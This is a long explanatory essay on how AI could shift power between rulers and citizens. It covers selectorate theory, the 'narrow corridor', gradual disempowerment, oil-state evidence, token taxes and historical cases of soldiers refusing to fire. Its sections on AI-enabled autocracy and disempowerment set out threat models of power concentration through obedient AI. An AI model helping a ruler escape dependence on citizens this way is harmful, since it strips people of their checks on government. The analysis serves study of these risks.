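# How AI could change the balance of power between governments and the people they rule

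## What rulers need from the people they rule

A ruler (the person or small group who directs a state, elected or not) needs others to pay taxes, fight, run offices and supply information. Because people can stop doing these things, they have some power over their rulers even where nobody votes. Artificial intelligence (AI) can do a growing share of this work. An AI-enabled state, one that uses AI for a large share of its policing, administration, defence or communication, might therefore need fewer people and have less reason to please them. But AI also gives citizens new capabilities, and it is unclear which effect will prevail.

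### Cooperation and its withdrawal

Gene Sharp, a theorist of nonviolent action, argued in *The Role of Power in Nonviolent Struggle* that rulers do not create their own power. To rule, they must direct other people's behaviour, draw on human and material resources, punish disobedience and run a bureaucracy, and all of this requires many separate groups to obey them.

Revenue comes mostly from people who work and trade, and they can strike, hide income or leave. Rentier states, which live on oil or other income that does not depend on their citizens' work, escape much of this pressure. Armed force comes from soldiers and police, who can refuse to fire or turn on the ruler. A force strong enough to protect a government is also strong enough to overthrow it, which political scientists call the guardianship dilemma. Administration, and with it state capacity (a government's ability to get its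 decisions carried out), depends on officials, who can object, refuse or work slowly. Information comes from nearly everyone, through tax returns, registers and reports from below, and people can keep quiet or lie.

A failed coup in Germany in March 1920 illustrates most of this. A naval brigade marched on Berlin to install Wolfgang Kapp, an official of the agricultural credit banks, as chancellor. The elected government asked its generals to resist, but all but one advised against it, saying that the German army does not shoot at the German army. The ministers fled. In *Arnold Brecht on the Kapp Putsch in 1920*, Brecht (1966), then a senior official in the chancellery, recalled that he put the metal stamps that made decrees official into his overcoat, told the plotters he recognized only the constitutional chancellor, and walked out. Most of the top civil servants also refused to serve.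 The central bank would not pay the plotters, according to the archive German History in Documents and Images, and a general strike cut off Berlin's electricity, gas and water. Kapp gave up on 17 March, the fifth day of the coup.

That week, soldiers who refused to fire on the rebels nearly brought down the lawful government, and clerks and workers who refused to cooperate with the rebels saved it. Brecht attributed the coup's failure equally to the strikers, the officials and the shallowness of the plot, so the case doesn't prove that refusal alone defeats a competent coup. He also explained that refusing had been easy for the officials because Kapp was attacking the constitutional president. Twelve years later, the president himself appointed the chancellors who ended German democracy, and civil servants had no such clear grounds for refusing.

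*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) notes that even dictators rely on supporters to administer the state and prevent uprisings, and that these supporters can abandon a leader they dislike. If AI that follows the dictator's commands did this work, the dictator would no longer need them. How much that matters depends on how many supporters a ruler needs without such AI, and on what the ruler has to give them.

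### Selectorate theory

Selectorate theory is the best-known systematic attempt to explain what rulers need from the people they rule. Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues (2001) set it out for general readers in *Political Competition and Economic Growth*. They assume that rulers want above all to stay in office. To do so, a ruler must keep the support of a group called the winning coalition. The selectorate is everyone who has some chance of joining that group.

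The selectorate and the coalition can differ greatly in size. When Richard I of England died in 1199, the selectorate consisted of 197 barons and the pope. In Saddam Hussein's Iraq, every adult had a vote, so the selectorate was huge, but the coalition was tiny, consisting of the Republican Guard and Saddam's kinsmen. Bill Clinton's coalition in 1992 was about 43 per cent of the electorate.

A ruler can reward supporters with private benefits, which go only to coalition members (business privileges, jobs for relatives, protection from the law), or with public goods such as courts, public health and national security, which reach everybody. Suppose the state has revenue of 100 million. Divided among a coalition of one million, that is 100 each; divided among one thousand, it is 100,000 each. If the same money spent on hospitals and courts would be worth 500 to every person in the country,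 the larger coalition does better with the public goods. Members of the smaller coalition would give up 100,000 to get 500, and a rival could win them over by promising the cash. So a ruler who depends on the larger coalition builds hospitals, and one who depends on the smaller coalition pays its members privately, regardless of how either feels about the public.

Coalition size affects loyalty too. *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, 2008) formally models a challenger who can offer defectors a generous first payment but cannot commit to keeping them in his coalition. Once in office he picks his own favourites, so a defector's chance of a lasting place is the size of the coalition divided by the size of the selectorate, or W/S. With a selectorate of ten million, that chance is one in ten if the coalition has a million members and one in ten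 thousand if it has a thousand. Members of the smaller coalition have far more to lose and almost no prospect of getting it back, so they will put up with a great deal of bad government. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues therefore observe that a ruler free to choose the institutions would choose universal suffrage with rigged elections, which gives him a vast pool of replacements and very few people to satisfy.

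A guard commander or security chief belongs to the ruler's coalition largely because of the work that he and his subordinates do. If AI can do that work, the ruler may be able to drop him and share the money among fewer people. In a democracy, the coalition consists of voters, and replacing clerks or soldiers with software leaves everyone's vote in place. But it could remove the people whose refusal to cooperate can stop a ruler from ignoring the vote.

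The statistical evidence for the theory is weaker than it first appeared. The main tests were published in *The Logic of Political Survival*, a 2003 book by the same four political scientists. Countries with large coalitions are mostly democracies (the correlation is about 0.8), so any test has to separate the effect of coalition size from the other effects of democracy. The book controlled only for the part of democracy that coalition size could not predict. *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival* (Clarke and Stone, 2008) showed that this is equivalent to leaving democracy out and attributing its effects to coalition size. When Clarke and Stone put democracy back in, 33 of the 70 published results either lost statistical significance or reversed direction. For example, larger coalitions were now associated with lower government spending instead of higher. The book's estimate that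 the largest coalitions add nearly 13.5 years to life expectancy was more than four times the corrected estimate.

In *Retesting Selectorate Theory*, Morrow, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2008) conceded the statistical point and ran new tests without the faulty method. Coalition size now had a significant effect in the predicted direction on 28 of 31 public goods and private benefits. In *A new indicator of coalition size*, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2022) replaced the original measure, which took only five values, with one that generally accounted for government policy better than eight standard indicators of regime type. These results are a real recovery for the theory, though its own inventors produced both. *Power Tool or Dull Blade?* raises a different problem that is harder to fix with better data. Where formal rules for replacing a ruler are missing or meaningless, as in many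 autocracies, it is unclear who counts as part of the selectorate or coalition at all. The theory's reasoning about incentives seems sound enough to use, but not for calculating how much worse life would get if a coalition shrank by half.

### The narrow corridor

The number of essential supporters a ruler has is also a poor guide to how well everyone else can organise. The economist Daron Acemoglu and the political scientist James Robinson take up this question in their 2019 book *The Narrow Corridor*. They argue that liberty depends on state and society each being strong enough to check the other, a range they call the corridor. "You need this conflict to be balanced," Acemoglu said in the MIT News article *The permanent struggle for liberty*. If the state overpowers society, the result is despotism. If society is so strong that the state cannot function, nobody protects people from one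 another.

Acemoglu and Robinson name each condition after Leviathan, Thomas Hobbes's word for the state. Their lecture slides, *The Narrow Corridor to Liberty*, give China as an example of the despotic Leviathan and the United States and Britain as examples of the shackled one. Their example of the absent Leviathan is the Tiv, a West African people who used accusations of witchcraft to bring down any man who acquired too much power. Staying in the corridor takes constant effort, because as the state takes on more, society has to organise more to control it. They call this the Red Queen effect, after the race in *Through the Looking-Glass*.

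*Weak, Despotic, or Inclusive?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2022) formalizes the argument in a model that explains why countries end up with such different states. An elite builds state capacity while society builds its ability to act collectively. The two then compete for power, and the winner sets policy. Each kind of capacity becomes easier to add once a side has passed a certain threshold, so small early leads grow. The state ends up weak if society starts well ahead and despotic if the elite does. If the two start roughly level, competition pushes both to keep building, and the state ends up with more capacity than a despotic one, because an elite that has already subdued society has little reason to build more.

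So something that strengthens the state may move a weak country into the corridor but push a balanced one out of it. Acemoglu and Robinson illustrate the three paths with Montenegro, Switzerland and Prussia. Comparing three histories is better for showing how the mechanism might work than for testing it. Still, if they are right, there is no single answer to whether AI strengthens the state, even if every country has the same technology.

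In *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) apply the idea of the corridor to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that meets or exceeds human ability on all decision-making tasks. They think a society could leave the corridor on either side. On the despotic side, AI makes monitoring cheap and lets a government automate decisions that officials used to make. Bullock, Hammond and Krier expect very few people to end up making decisions if leaders can control the systems and nobody has deliberately built in wider input.

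Bullock and colleagues also consider what happens if AI spreads faster among private individuals and groups than through government, and the state loses authority. They treat a state too weak to govern as a danger in its own right. They draw on the political scientist James C. Scott's idea of legibility, the degree to which officials can see and measure what a society is doing. AI could let a government analyse vast streams of data as they arrive, but it could also help people build opaque financial structures or synthetic identities. Billions of AI agents acting for their users might produce more activity than any agency could follow. Bullock and colleagues expect an arms race between the uses of AI that make society more legible and those that make it less so.

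They also have a historical reason to think the corridor is fragile. According to an argument they cite, industrial employment made mass mobilisation both more likely and harder to suppress, and democratic governments adapted with social security and formal collective bargaining. Workers' power over the state came partly from how goods were made, so another technology could weaken it. This is an argument by analogy, and they do not estimate which way out of the corridor is more likely. Their two-sided picture also leaves out companies that supply AI to the police. Such a company is neither "the state" nor "society" as Acemoglu and Robinson define them, and it could gain power relative to both.

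### What AI agents can do

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks by itself, using software or machines. When Bullock and colleagues reviewed more than a thousand uses of AI in the US government's inventory, begun in 2023, they found mostly tools for sorting data and supporting decisions, and no agents that completed varied and complex tasks on their own. As of December 2026, agents work alone or in large teams and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They can search records, read long files, draft documents, and write and run programs, which together make up much of the office work of government. Robots are less advanced, so AI can prepare an arrest warrant far more easily than it can make the arrest. Methods for controlling and monitoring agents are still imperfect, which is a drawback for any ruler who wants to depend on them.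 A government can also have a capable system and use it badly. Bullock and colleagues describe a tax department whose fraud-detection model identified bogus firms. Inspectors confirmed that the firms did not exist, but the department still followed up late and inconsistently because it had no clear procedure for acting on the warnings.

AI could change how much rulers depend on taxpayers and workers, soldiers and police, civil servants, and information that people can withhold. It also affects the balance of power through surveillance, automated enforcement, what citizens are told, and the tools it gives citizens. These effects could combine in emergency rule, a coup or a lasting autocracy. People have proposed limiting them through constitutions, statutes, the design of AI systems, and the terms on which companies supply those systems.

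## Taxpayers and workers

If AI did most of the work, governments could no longer raise most of their money by taxing workers' pay and the things they buy with it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that states' dependence on their citizens may do more than elections to make states serve the public, and that people overlook this dependence because every state has always had it. The paper defines gradual disempowerment as a loss of human influence over the state, the economy and culture through many separate decisions to replace people with AI. This can happen without anyone planning it, even if every AI system does what its user asks.

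*The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) describes a similar process that ends with a small elite holding nearly all wealth and power. Carvalho calls this outcome a tail risk, meaning that it may be unlikely but would be catastrophic.

### From wages to public services

AI would first change who gets paid. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and the people they displaced moved to other work, often work that needed more thought. Carvalho doubts that this will happen again, because once AI can do the thinking, there may be few tasks left that only people can do. A firm that replaces staff with AI pays the owners of models, chips and data centres instead of paying wages. Wages across the economy could still rise at first. In a simplified simulation by Kulveit and colleagues, they rise as automation proceeds and then collapse before it is complete,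 so a few years of rising pay would not refute the argument.

Tax revenue would move with income. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, use a formula from the economists Korinek and Lockwood for the most that a government can raise by taxing labour, as a share of GDP:

(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is capital's share of income, and ε is an elasticity that measures how much taxable work shrinks when the tax on it rises. With an illustrative ε of 0.5, the ceiling on revenue from taxing work is about 46 per cent of GDP if capital receives 40 per cent of income, but under 10 per cent if capital receives 90 per cent. Carvalho thinks governments would then have to tax capital instead, just as unemployment was driving up welfare claims. He expects the AI companies to bargain over the new taxes and gain a say in how the state spends the money.

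Workers would also lose the power to halt production and services by striking. The general strike against Kapp worked because Berlin's power stations and waterworks needed people to run them. Kulveit and colleagues expect unions to lose leverage once employers can use AI instead. Carvalho likewise traces the welfare state partly to elites' fear that riots and strikes would disrupt production. Elites would lose that reason to compromise if production could continue without workers.

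A state that taxes wages recovers some of the cost of a school or a clinic, because educated and healthy people earn more. Kulveit and colleagues, drawing on the historical sociologist Charles Tilly, trace public education and wider political rights partly to states' need for skilled workers and willing soldiers. They add that autocratic governments in South Korea and Taiwan invested in education for economic reasons, and that this helped both countries become democracies about two generations later. In *Tearing at the Seams?*, von Knebel (2026) reviews the research on why democracies arose and also finds support for a link between democracy and the rising value of educated workers. But he points out that the gains from schooling took decades to arrive and spread across the whole economy, so an individual factory owner had little reason to pay for them. The people who supported schooling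 must therefore have considered longer-term and broader benefits than profit required, and such people might continue to support it after it stops being profitable.

If AI did the skilled work, schools and hospitals would cost as much as before and bring in much less revenue. Carvalho concludes that elites would have no material interest in the population's health, skills or welfare, which is probably too strong. Infectious diseases spread to rich people too, and Carvalho acknowledges that businesses would value ordinary people as customers as long as they had money to spend. Still, these are much weaker reasons to educate a child for fifteen years than states have now.

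### How far the change has gone

So far, very little of this shows up in the national accounts. Kulveit and colleagues put labour's share of US GDP at around 60 per cent and say it has been remarkably stable for more than a century. Carvalho cites research in which workers' share of US income has fallen to its lowest level since the Great Depression. These descriptions conflict less than they seem to, because estimates depend on what counts as labour income, and some current ones are nearer 55 per cent. A fall of several percentage points is large by historical standards but small compared with a scenario in which the share approaches zero. Much of the fall happened before AI could have caused it, and Carvalho attributes it mainly to offshoring and weaker unions.

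The evidence on jobs is more suggestive. Irwin and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Brynjolfsson and others, which found that employment worsened by 16 per cent among early-career workers in the occupations most exposed to AI, while it held steady for experienced workers in the same occupations. This is a substantial effect on one group, but it doesn't establish that total demand for labour is falling. Firms may be hiring fewer beginners for temporary reasons, or hiring elsewhere. Irwin and colleagues also cite a 2026 White House report in which estimates of AI's eventual effect on world GDP run from 1 per cent to 45 per cent, too wide a range to draw conclusions from.

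Taxes on labour are still the largest source of government revenue, and workers still receive more than half of income, so a state that neglected its workers today would go bankrupt. These shares have changed little so far, but given what AI agents can already do, that may be because organisations adopt new tools slowly rather than because of a limit on what they could automate.

Even a slow change could hurt workers badly. Irwin and colleagues cite Britain from about 1790 to 1830, when output per worker grew quickly but real wages stagnated. New jobs took about forty years to appear.

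### When revolt pays

People who have lost their economic leverage can still threaten to overthrow the government. Acemoglu and Robinson (2005), in *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy*, model what that threat is worth. Their condition is easiest to see in a slightly extended form. Suppose an elite receives a share s of the country's income and everyone else divides the remaining 1 − s. A successful revolt destroys a share m of output, and the rebels divide what is left. Revolt succeeds with probability q, and rebels who fail get nothing. On average, then, revolt pays when

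q(1 − m) > 1 − s

If the elite receives 60 per cent of income, and a revolt would be certain to succeed but would destroy 30 per cent of output (s = 0.6, q = 1, m = 0.3), the rebels would end up with 70 per cent of the original output, compared with the 40 per cent they have now. To make revolt pointless, the elite has to give them 30 per cent of output, through wages, welfare or whatever else they will accept.

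Suppose that in a second country automation has raised the elite's share to 90 per cent, and automated policing and weapons have cut a revolt's chance of success to one in ten (s = 0.9, m = 0.3, q = 0.1). Revolt is worth 0.07 on average and staying quiet is worth 0.1, so the elite need not concede anything. Inequality is much greater than in the first country, but the fall in q has removed the pressure to reduce it. If success were still certain, the elite would have to give up 0.6 of output, twice as much as in the first country. Revolt would again be worth more than staying quiet if its chance of success rose above one in seven.

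Acemoglu and Robinson's own version has no q because it treats success as certain. The condition is then s > m, meaning that people gain from revolt if the elite's share of income is larger than the share of output that revolt destroys. Adding q requires an assumption about what happens to people who try and fail. If they kept their old income, the expected gain from revolt would be q(s − m), which is positive in the second country too (0.06 of output), and only the cost of taking part would deter people. So a ruler who wants to concede nothing has to punish failed rebels as well as defeat them.

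A more basic problem is that "the people" do not decide anything together. Everyone gains from a successful revolution, including those who stayed at home, so each person would rather others took the risk. The 2005 book discusses three ways round this: persuading people that taking part is worthwhile in itself, paying those who do, and reserving the gains for them. It then returns to the simple condition for most purposes. Apolte (2010), in *Why is there no Revolution in North-Korea?*, objects that this infers what a group will do from what would benefit it as a whole, which he calls a long and misleading tradition in the social sciences. North Korea is a good example, since people there would have gained from a revolt long ago, judging by income alone. If Apolte is right, fear of revolution already restrains many rulers less than the first case implies, so AI could remove less restraint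 on them.

The formula also leaves out strikes, emigration, soldiers changing sides and conflict within the elite. Workers who can halt production, for example, may win concessions without overthrowing anyone. AI could therefore reduce people's leverage without changing any term in the formula.

Von Knebel doubts that fear of revolt was the main cause of modern democracy. His chief evidence is that countries where many citizens own guns are not noticeably more democratic. This is weak evidence, because mass protests and general strikes depend much more on numbers than on private weapons. He does quote Earl Grey, the prime minister behind Britain's 1832 electoral reform, as saying that its aim was "to prevent the necessity of revolution". Von Knebel gives more weight to rulers' need for mass armies and educated workers, which AI could also reduce.

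### What oil states show

No country has yet lived on the output of machines, so writers on this subject, including Kulveit and colleagues, von Knebel, and Irwin and colleagues, usually look to rentier states for comparison. The comparison is reasonable because oil also gives a government money that most citizens did nothing to produce. But the statistical evidence that oil makes countries less democratic is weaker than these writers imply.

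The classic test is by Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*. He used data on 113 states between 1971 and 1997 (2,183 country-years) and scored each country's democracy from 0 to 10. An extra ten percentage points of GDP in fuel exports went with a score about a third of a point lower five years later (coefficient −0.0346), after allowing for income, the Muslim share of the population, membership of the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries), the country's earlier score and the year. Mineral exports had a similar effect, which suggests that the pattern is not specific to oil.

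Ross set out three possible explanations:

- **Money.** A government with oil can keep taxes low, buy support, and discourage the growth of independent groups that might make demands.
- **Repression.** It can spend more on its security forces.
- **Modernisation.** Wealth from oil does not bring the education and specialised work that help people to organise and bargain.

The first two apply quite well to AI. The third applies less well to countries where people are already educated, though those people's skills would give them less bargaining power than before.

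A footnote in Ross's article contains the main reason for caution. When he ran the analysis with fixed effects, which in essence compare each country with itself at other times, oil was no longer statistically significant. Oil states might be less democratic for reasons that long predate the oil, such as their colonial history, and comparisons between countries cannot easily rule this out. (Most of Ross's other variables lost significance too, so the result may also reflect how little many countries changed over 27 years.)

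In *A Reappraisal of the Resource Curse* (2008; final version 2011), Haber and Menaldo objected that earlier studies compared countries with one another and used data that began too late, often long after a country had started to export oil. They assembled much longer historical series and looked at what happened within each country as its dependence on oil or minerals rose and fell. They tested for long-run relationships and estimated models in which past levels of democracy affect present ones. They found that greater dependence was not associated with the undermining of democracy or with less complete transitions to it.

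Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that Haber and Menaldo's own data do show a negative relationship between oil wealth and democracy after the 1970s, when many governments nationalised their oil industries and began to collect the profits themselves. Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, also suggest that the effect may exist only in certain periods or places. The United States and Canada grew rich partly on natural resources and remained democracies, and oil revenue arguably paid for decades of democracy in Venezuela. If the effect depends on who receives the income, a country whose AI profits go to private shareholders is in a different position from one whose government owns the data centres.

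Norway is the usual counterexample. In 1995 its fuel exports came to 13.5 per cent of GDP, which put it sixteenth on Ross's list of oil-reliant states, one place above Iran. By his coefficient, that much oil should lower a country's democracy score by about 0.47 points. OECD membership is associated with a score 1.47 points higher, a difference about three times the size of the oil effect, although Ross notes that scholars disagree about why. Norway was an established democracy with a working tax system before it found oil, and it kept taxing its citizens afterwards. So income that does not depend on citizens need not destroy institutions that are already strong. This is encouraging for rich democracies that adopt AI, but much less so for countries that would receive the income before they had built strong institutions.

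But Norway was never close to the full AI scenario. Most Norwegians still had jobs outside the oil industry, and the state needed them as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Even Saudi Arabia needs people to staff its police. A state that could replace all these people with AI would depend on its population less than any oil state has, so evidence from oil states can't show whether even good institutions would survive.

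### Votes without economic leverage

Displaced workers would keep their votes, but whether those votes would be enough to protect them depends partly on why people have the vote at all. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, argue that elites facing unrest could have offered payments to end it, but everybody knew the payments might stop when the unrest did. In their account, elites extended the vote instead because it changed who would make future decisions, which committed them to keep redistributing after the threat of unrest had passed.

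Their later book distinguishes two kinds of power. De jure power comes from institutions, such as the right to choose a government. De facto power is the ability to overwhelm the other side, by fighting or by other means. Automation would reduce most people's de facto power but not their de jure power, at least at first. The disagreement is about how long people can keep their de jure power once their de facto power has fallen.

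Pensioners are some evidence that votes can protect people for a long time after their labour is no longer needed. They do little paid work and cannot usefully go on strike. Yet Carvalho reports that poverty among older Americans fell from 30 per cent in 1967 to 13 per cent in 2000, and that rising Social Security benefits explain the entire fall. He thinks that rich countries can no longer afford their welfare states, but that no politician could dismantle them. This is hard to reconcile with his claim that elites pay for welfare only while they need the recipients' labour. Pensioners' votes seem to be a large part of the explanation. But pensioners also paid in while they were working, and today's workers defend pensions that they expect to draw. Neither would be true in a country where few people had ever had a job.

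There are also reasons to expect the vote to weaken. Von Knebel describes a vicious circle in which greater inequality makes redistribution more expensive for the rich, so they try harder to block it, and their success increases inequality further. Kulveit and colleagues expect elections to continue but matter less, as politicians rely on AI to recommend laws, draft them and explain existing ones. Democracies also often fail without AI. According to research that von Knebel cites, 42 countries were becoming more autocratic in 2023, and only about a fifth of democracies that start to become autocratic avoid a breakdown. Workers in all those countries still had their economic leverage, but it did not prevent the decline. Losing that leverage may therefore matter less than Kulveit and colleagues think, or institutions may already be so fragile that any further loss would endanger them.

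How easily capital can move also matters. Von Knebel draws on the political scientist Carles Boix, who argued that elites tolerate democracy more readily when they can take their wealth abroad, because this limits how much voters can tax them. Oil fields cannot be moved, so their owners have more to fear from an election. Von Knebel worries that AI wealth may be similarly hard to move. Carvalho has the opposite worry, that AI companies could assign their profits to tax havens and leave governments unable to pay for welfare. Both could be right about different parts of the industry, since data centres are hard to move but profits are easy to move. If Boix's argument holds, the owners of AI wealth have a motive to attack democracy when voters can tax that wealth, but voters have little to gain from voting if they can't tax it.

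### Taxes, guaranteed income and ownership

The token tax proposed by Irwin and colleagues is the most detailed of the recent tax proposals. Language models process text in small pieces called tokens, and companies usually bill by the token. The tax would add a percentage to that bill. Only final consumers would pay it, not businesses that buy AI services to make something else. Countries would collect the tax where people use the AI, wherever the model runs. This would give some revenue to the many countries that have no large AI companies, and it would make profit-shifting less useful.

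AI companies could under-report their tokens, because customers see only the final output and not everything the model generated to produce it. Irwin and colleagues propose making the cloud companies that run the models act as auditors. The auditors would first check the token counts from outside. If that failed, they would charge a standard amount based on average use. As a last resort, they would inspect the system's internal workings.

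Irwin and colleagues discuss objections that the tax could slow innovation, that the leading AI countries could veto it, and that a tax on computing operations might work better. They also say that economists still need to model how much of the cost companies would pass on to customers and how much useful activity the tax would prevent. The tax would also miss people who run models on their own machines. Carvalho describes an extreme case in which a rich family converts its car factory to make robots, which then grow the family's food and do its housework. Nobody buys or sells anything, so there is no transaction to tax.

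Irwin and colleagues want governments to act soon, before they lose the incentive to look after their citizens. Passing a token tax early makes sense because AI companies will probably be harder to tax once they are richer. But the tax would not oblige a later government to spend the revenue on the public, and a government funded by a token tax is closer to a rentier state than one funded by income tax. The token tax's one advantage here is that it falls on consumers, so the government would keep some interest in people having money to spend.

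A guaranteed income is the usual answer to mass unemployment, but Carvalho objects that elites who no longer needed workers would have no reason to provide one. Kulveit and colleagues raise a problem that would remain even if they did. People who now fund the state through their taxes would come to depend on its payments, which would give the government economic leverage over them. A ruler could cut the payment, delay it, or make it conditional on good behaviour. Ross, writing about oil states, cites scholars who found that Saudi Arabia used spending programmes to reduce pressure for democracy. A government can keep its people comfortable without having to answer to them, a danger that Irwin and colleagues miss when they wrongly say that most people in Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty.

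The strength of this objection depends on how easily a ruler can stop the payments. A universal payment at a rate fixed by law is harder to use against people than one that officials grant case by case, because cutting it would anger everybody at once. But this protects people only if they can act on their anger, so a guaranteed income is safest in countries where people already have some power over their government, and these countries need the protection least.

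Broad ownership of capital would go further. If most households held shares in the companies that own AI systems and data centres, they would have an income that did not depend on state payments. The state would also have to raise much of its revenue by taxing them, so it would depend on them for money roughly as it does now. This would be easiest to arrange while wages are still high enough for people to save, or while governments can still afford to buy shares on their behalf. A state fund that held the shares and paid out dividends would be less secure than individual ownership, because a ruler could stop its payments much as he could stop a guaranteed income.

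Individual ownership also has weaknesses. People in need may sell their shares, and millions of small shareholders may have little say in how a company behaves. Carvalho puts more emphasis on control. He would have competition authorities limit the accumulation of economic power even where consumer prices stay low, and he would choose some legislators by lot to make them harder to capture. Property also needs protection from the state. As Kulveit and colleagues observe, governments have often seized it, and an owner who wants it back needs a court that will rule against the government and officials who will enforce the judgment.

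## Soldiers and police

A government that no longer depended on its citizens' taxes would still need someone to enforce its decisions and keep it in office. So far, governments have relied on soldiers and police, who can obey an order to fire on a crowd, avoid carrying it out, or remove the person who gave it. Kulveit and colleagues add that a government can't do too much harm to the part of the population its forces come from, because those forces might overthrow it or stand by while others do.

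### The guardianship dilemma

In the older version of the guardianship dilemma, a strong army might overthrow the ruler in a coup, and a weak one might lose to rebels. In *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma* (2022), the political scientist Jack Paine added a second kind of disloyalty, in which the military lets an outside movement win instead of seizing power itself. How tempting that is depends on what officers expect to happen to them afterwards. Professional officers have skills that any government could use, so they may expect to keep their careers. Officers who got their posts because they are the ruler's relatives or belong to his ethnic group expect to lose everything if he falls, so they have more reason to fight, even if they are less capable.

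The option of standing aside can raise what a ruler has to offer a commander to keep him loyal. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the commander's position is worth 10 to him, and that he gets nothing if he fights for the ruler and loses. A coup would succeed half the time and be worth 12 if it did, so on average it is worth 6. If he stands aside, the new government will keep him on in a post worth 7. While he has an 80 per cent chance of clearing the streets, obeying is worth 8, so he obeys. Then the crowd grows and his chance falls to 50 per cent, which makes obeying worth only 5. A ruler who thought only about coups might raise the value of the position to 13, which would make obeying worth 6.5. But the commander would still do better by standing aside, so the ruler has to offer more than 14.

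Bangladesh in August 2024 is a recent example of an army letting a movement win. The night before Prime Minister Sheikh Hasina fled the country, her army chief and his generals decided that troops would not fire on civilians to enforce a curfew, according to officers cited in *Bangladesh army refused to suppress protest, sealing Hasina's fate* (Paul, Kaushik and Ghoshal, 2024). The European Union's asylum agency, the EUAA, also reports that junior officers increasingly resisted orders to shoot and told the army chief so.

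In October 2025, CAPSAT, an elite army unit in Madagascar, joined protests against the president and told other units to refuse to shoot (DW, *Madagascar*, 2025). Within days, on 14 October, its leader announced that the military had taken power and would form a council of officers to do the president's job, according to the charity Money for Madagascar (2025). People who welcome soldiers' refusal to fire may therefore end up with a military government.

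### Beijing and Leipzig in 1989

On 18 May 1989, China's leaders ordered Major General Xu Qinxian to send 15,000 troops and 200 to 300 armoured vehicles from his 38th Group Army into Beijing within two days and impose martial law on the pro-democracy protests there. The New York Times' *The Secret Trial of the General Who Refused to Attack Tiananmen Square* puts the whole initial force at 50,000, so Xu commanded nearly a third of it.

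Xu refused to lead them. The trial transcript in Human Rights in China's *The Case of Xu Qinxian Resisting the Martial Law Order* (2025) records his reasons. He told the military court that the lines are clear in battle, but that here good people and bad people, soldiers and residents, would be mixed together. He had proposed keeping the army in the suburbs as a deterrent while the country's leading bodies discussed the matter properly. He said his superiors had appointed him and could dismiss him.

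They dismissed him, but it made little difference to the operation. Xu had telephoned the order to his army's political commissar, and he told the court that he had not obstructed the unit. He thought the unit should carry out the order but wanted no part in it himself. The army entered Beijing about two weeks later and opened fire on civilians on 3 and 4 June, as NTD's *Rare Video Emerges of Chinese General's Secret Trial for Defying Tiananmen Orders* recounts. Xu got five years in prison, which *The general who refused to crush Tiananmen's protesters* calls relatively lenient. The prosecutors were especially angry about the publicity. Foreign news agencies had reported the refusal, and leaflets in Tiananmen Square called Xu a hero of democracy. His refusal showed protesters and other officers that the army was divided.

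People in Leipzig had Beijing in mind when they prepared to demonstrate on 9 October 1989. Hospitals had cleared wards and set aside extra blood, according to Chronik der Wende's *The Fall of the Wall*, and *9 October in Leipzig* mentions rumours of tanks and an order to shoot. About 70,000 people marched anyway. Security forces were ready to break up the march at the central station, but the police chief saw the size of the crowd and suggested retreat. The acting local secretary of the ruling party could not reach the national leader, Erich Honecker, by telephone and revoked the order on his own authority. The forces withdrew at 6.35 p.m., according to the Museum in der Runden Ecke's *October 9, 1989*.

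In these accounts, local leaders decided not to shoot in Leipzig, though the night is often remembered as one when soldiers refused. The leaders had no instructions from Berlin and doubted they could control the crowd. Personal ties between the forces and the public did not guarantee restraint. That same weekend, East German forces had beaten peaceful demonstrators. A man in one crowd told the Los Angeles Times (1989) that his brother and brother-in-law were both in the militia, and that he had cried when he saw what the militia did.

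The two cases differ most in how superiors responded to the person who hesitated. China's leaders were determined to use force and had other commanders, so they could replace Xu when he refused. In Leipzig, nobody overruled the local secretary when he hesitated, so the security forces held back.

### What defections achieve

Stephan and Chenoweth, in *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2008), compared 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006, most of which aimed to bring down a government, expel an occupier or win independence. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53 per cent of the time and violent ones 26 per cent. They counted a defection only when security forces widely failed to carry out orders, so neither ordinary desertion nor the defection of a single general like Xu would qualify.

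Among the 94 nonviolent campaigns in the final analysis, defections multiplied the odds of success by 46. This means that the ratio of the chance of success to the chance of failure rose 46-fold, not that success became 46 times more probable. If a campaign without defections were half as likely to succeed as to fail, with defections it would be 23 times as likely to succeed as to fail. Leaving partial successes aside, its chance of success would rise from 33 per cent to about 96 per cent. The effect is very large, but with 94 campaigns, reclassifying a few could change the estimate a lot.

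A campaign's success may also cause some defections, because officers watch who is winning and some change sides when the ruler is about to fall. Stephan and Chenoweth recorded each campaign only at its peak, and they say that this design can't establish cause. Nonviolent campaigns can also succeed without defections, which occurred in about 52 per cent of the successful ones. Stephan and Chenoweth suggest that civilians and officials can withdraw their support even when soldiers do not, as in many of the European revolutions of 1989.

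Researchers disagree about whether peaceful methods make soldiers more likely to defect. Stephan and Chenoweth expected this but found no significant effect. Gates, Dahl and Nygård (2016) report in *Standing Idly by during the Revolution* that nonviolent tactics are much more likely than violent ones to lead to defection. They count soldiers who stand idly by as defectors, which may explain some of the difference, since doing nothing is easier and safer than mutiny.

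*A long walk to freedom* (Williamson, 2018), a study of 250 uprisings between 1945 and 2006, found that nonviolent campaigns become less likely to succeed the longer they last, partly because people stop taking part and partly because defections become less likely. A ruler may therefore need forces that stay loyal for the first few years, after which most of the danger from a peaceful movement has passed.

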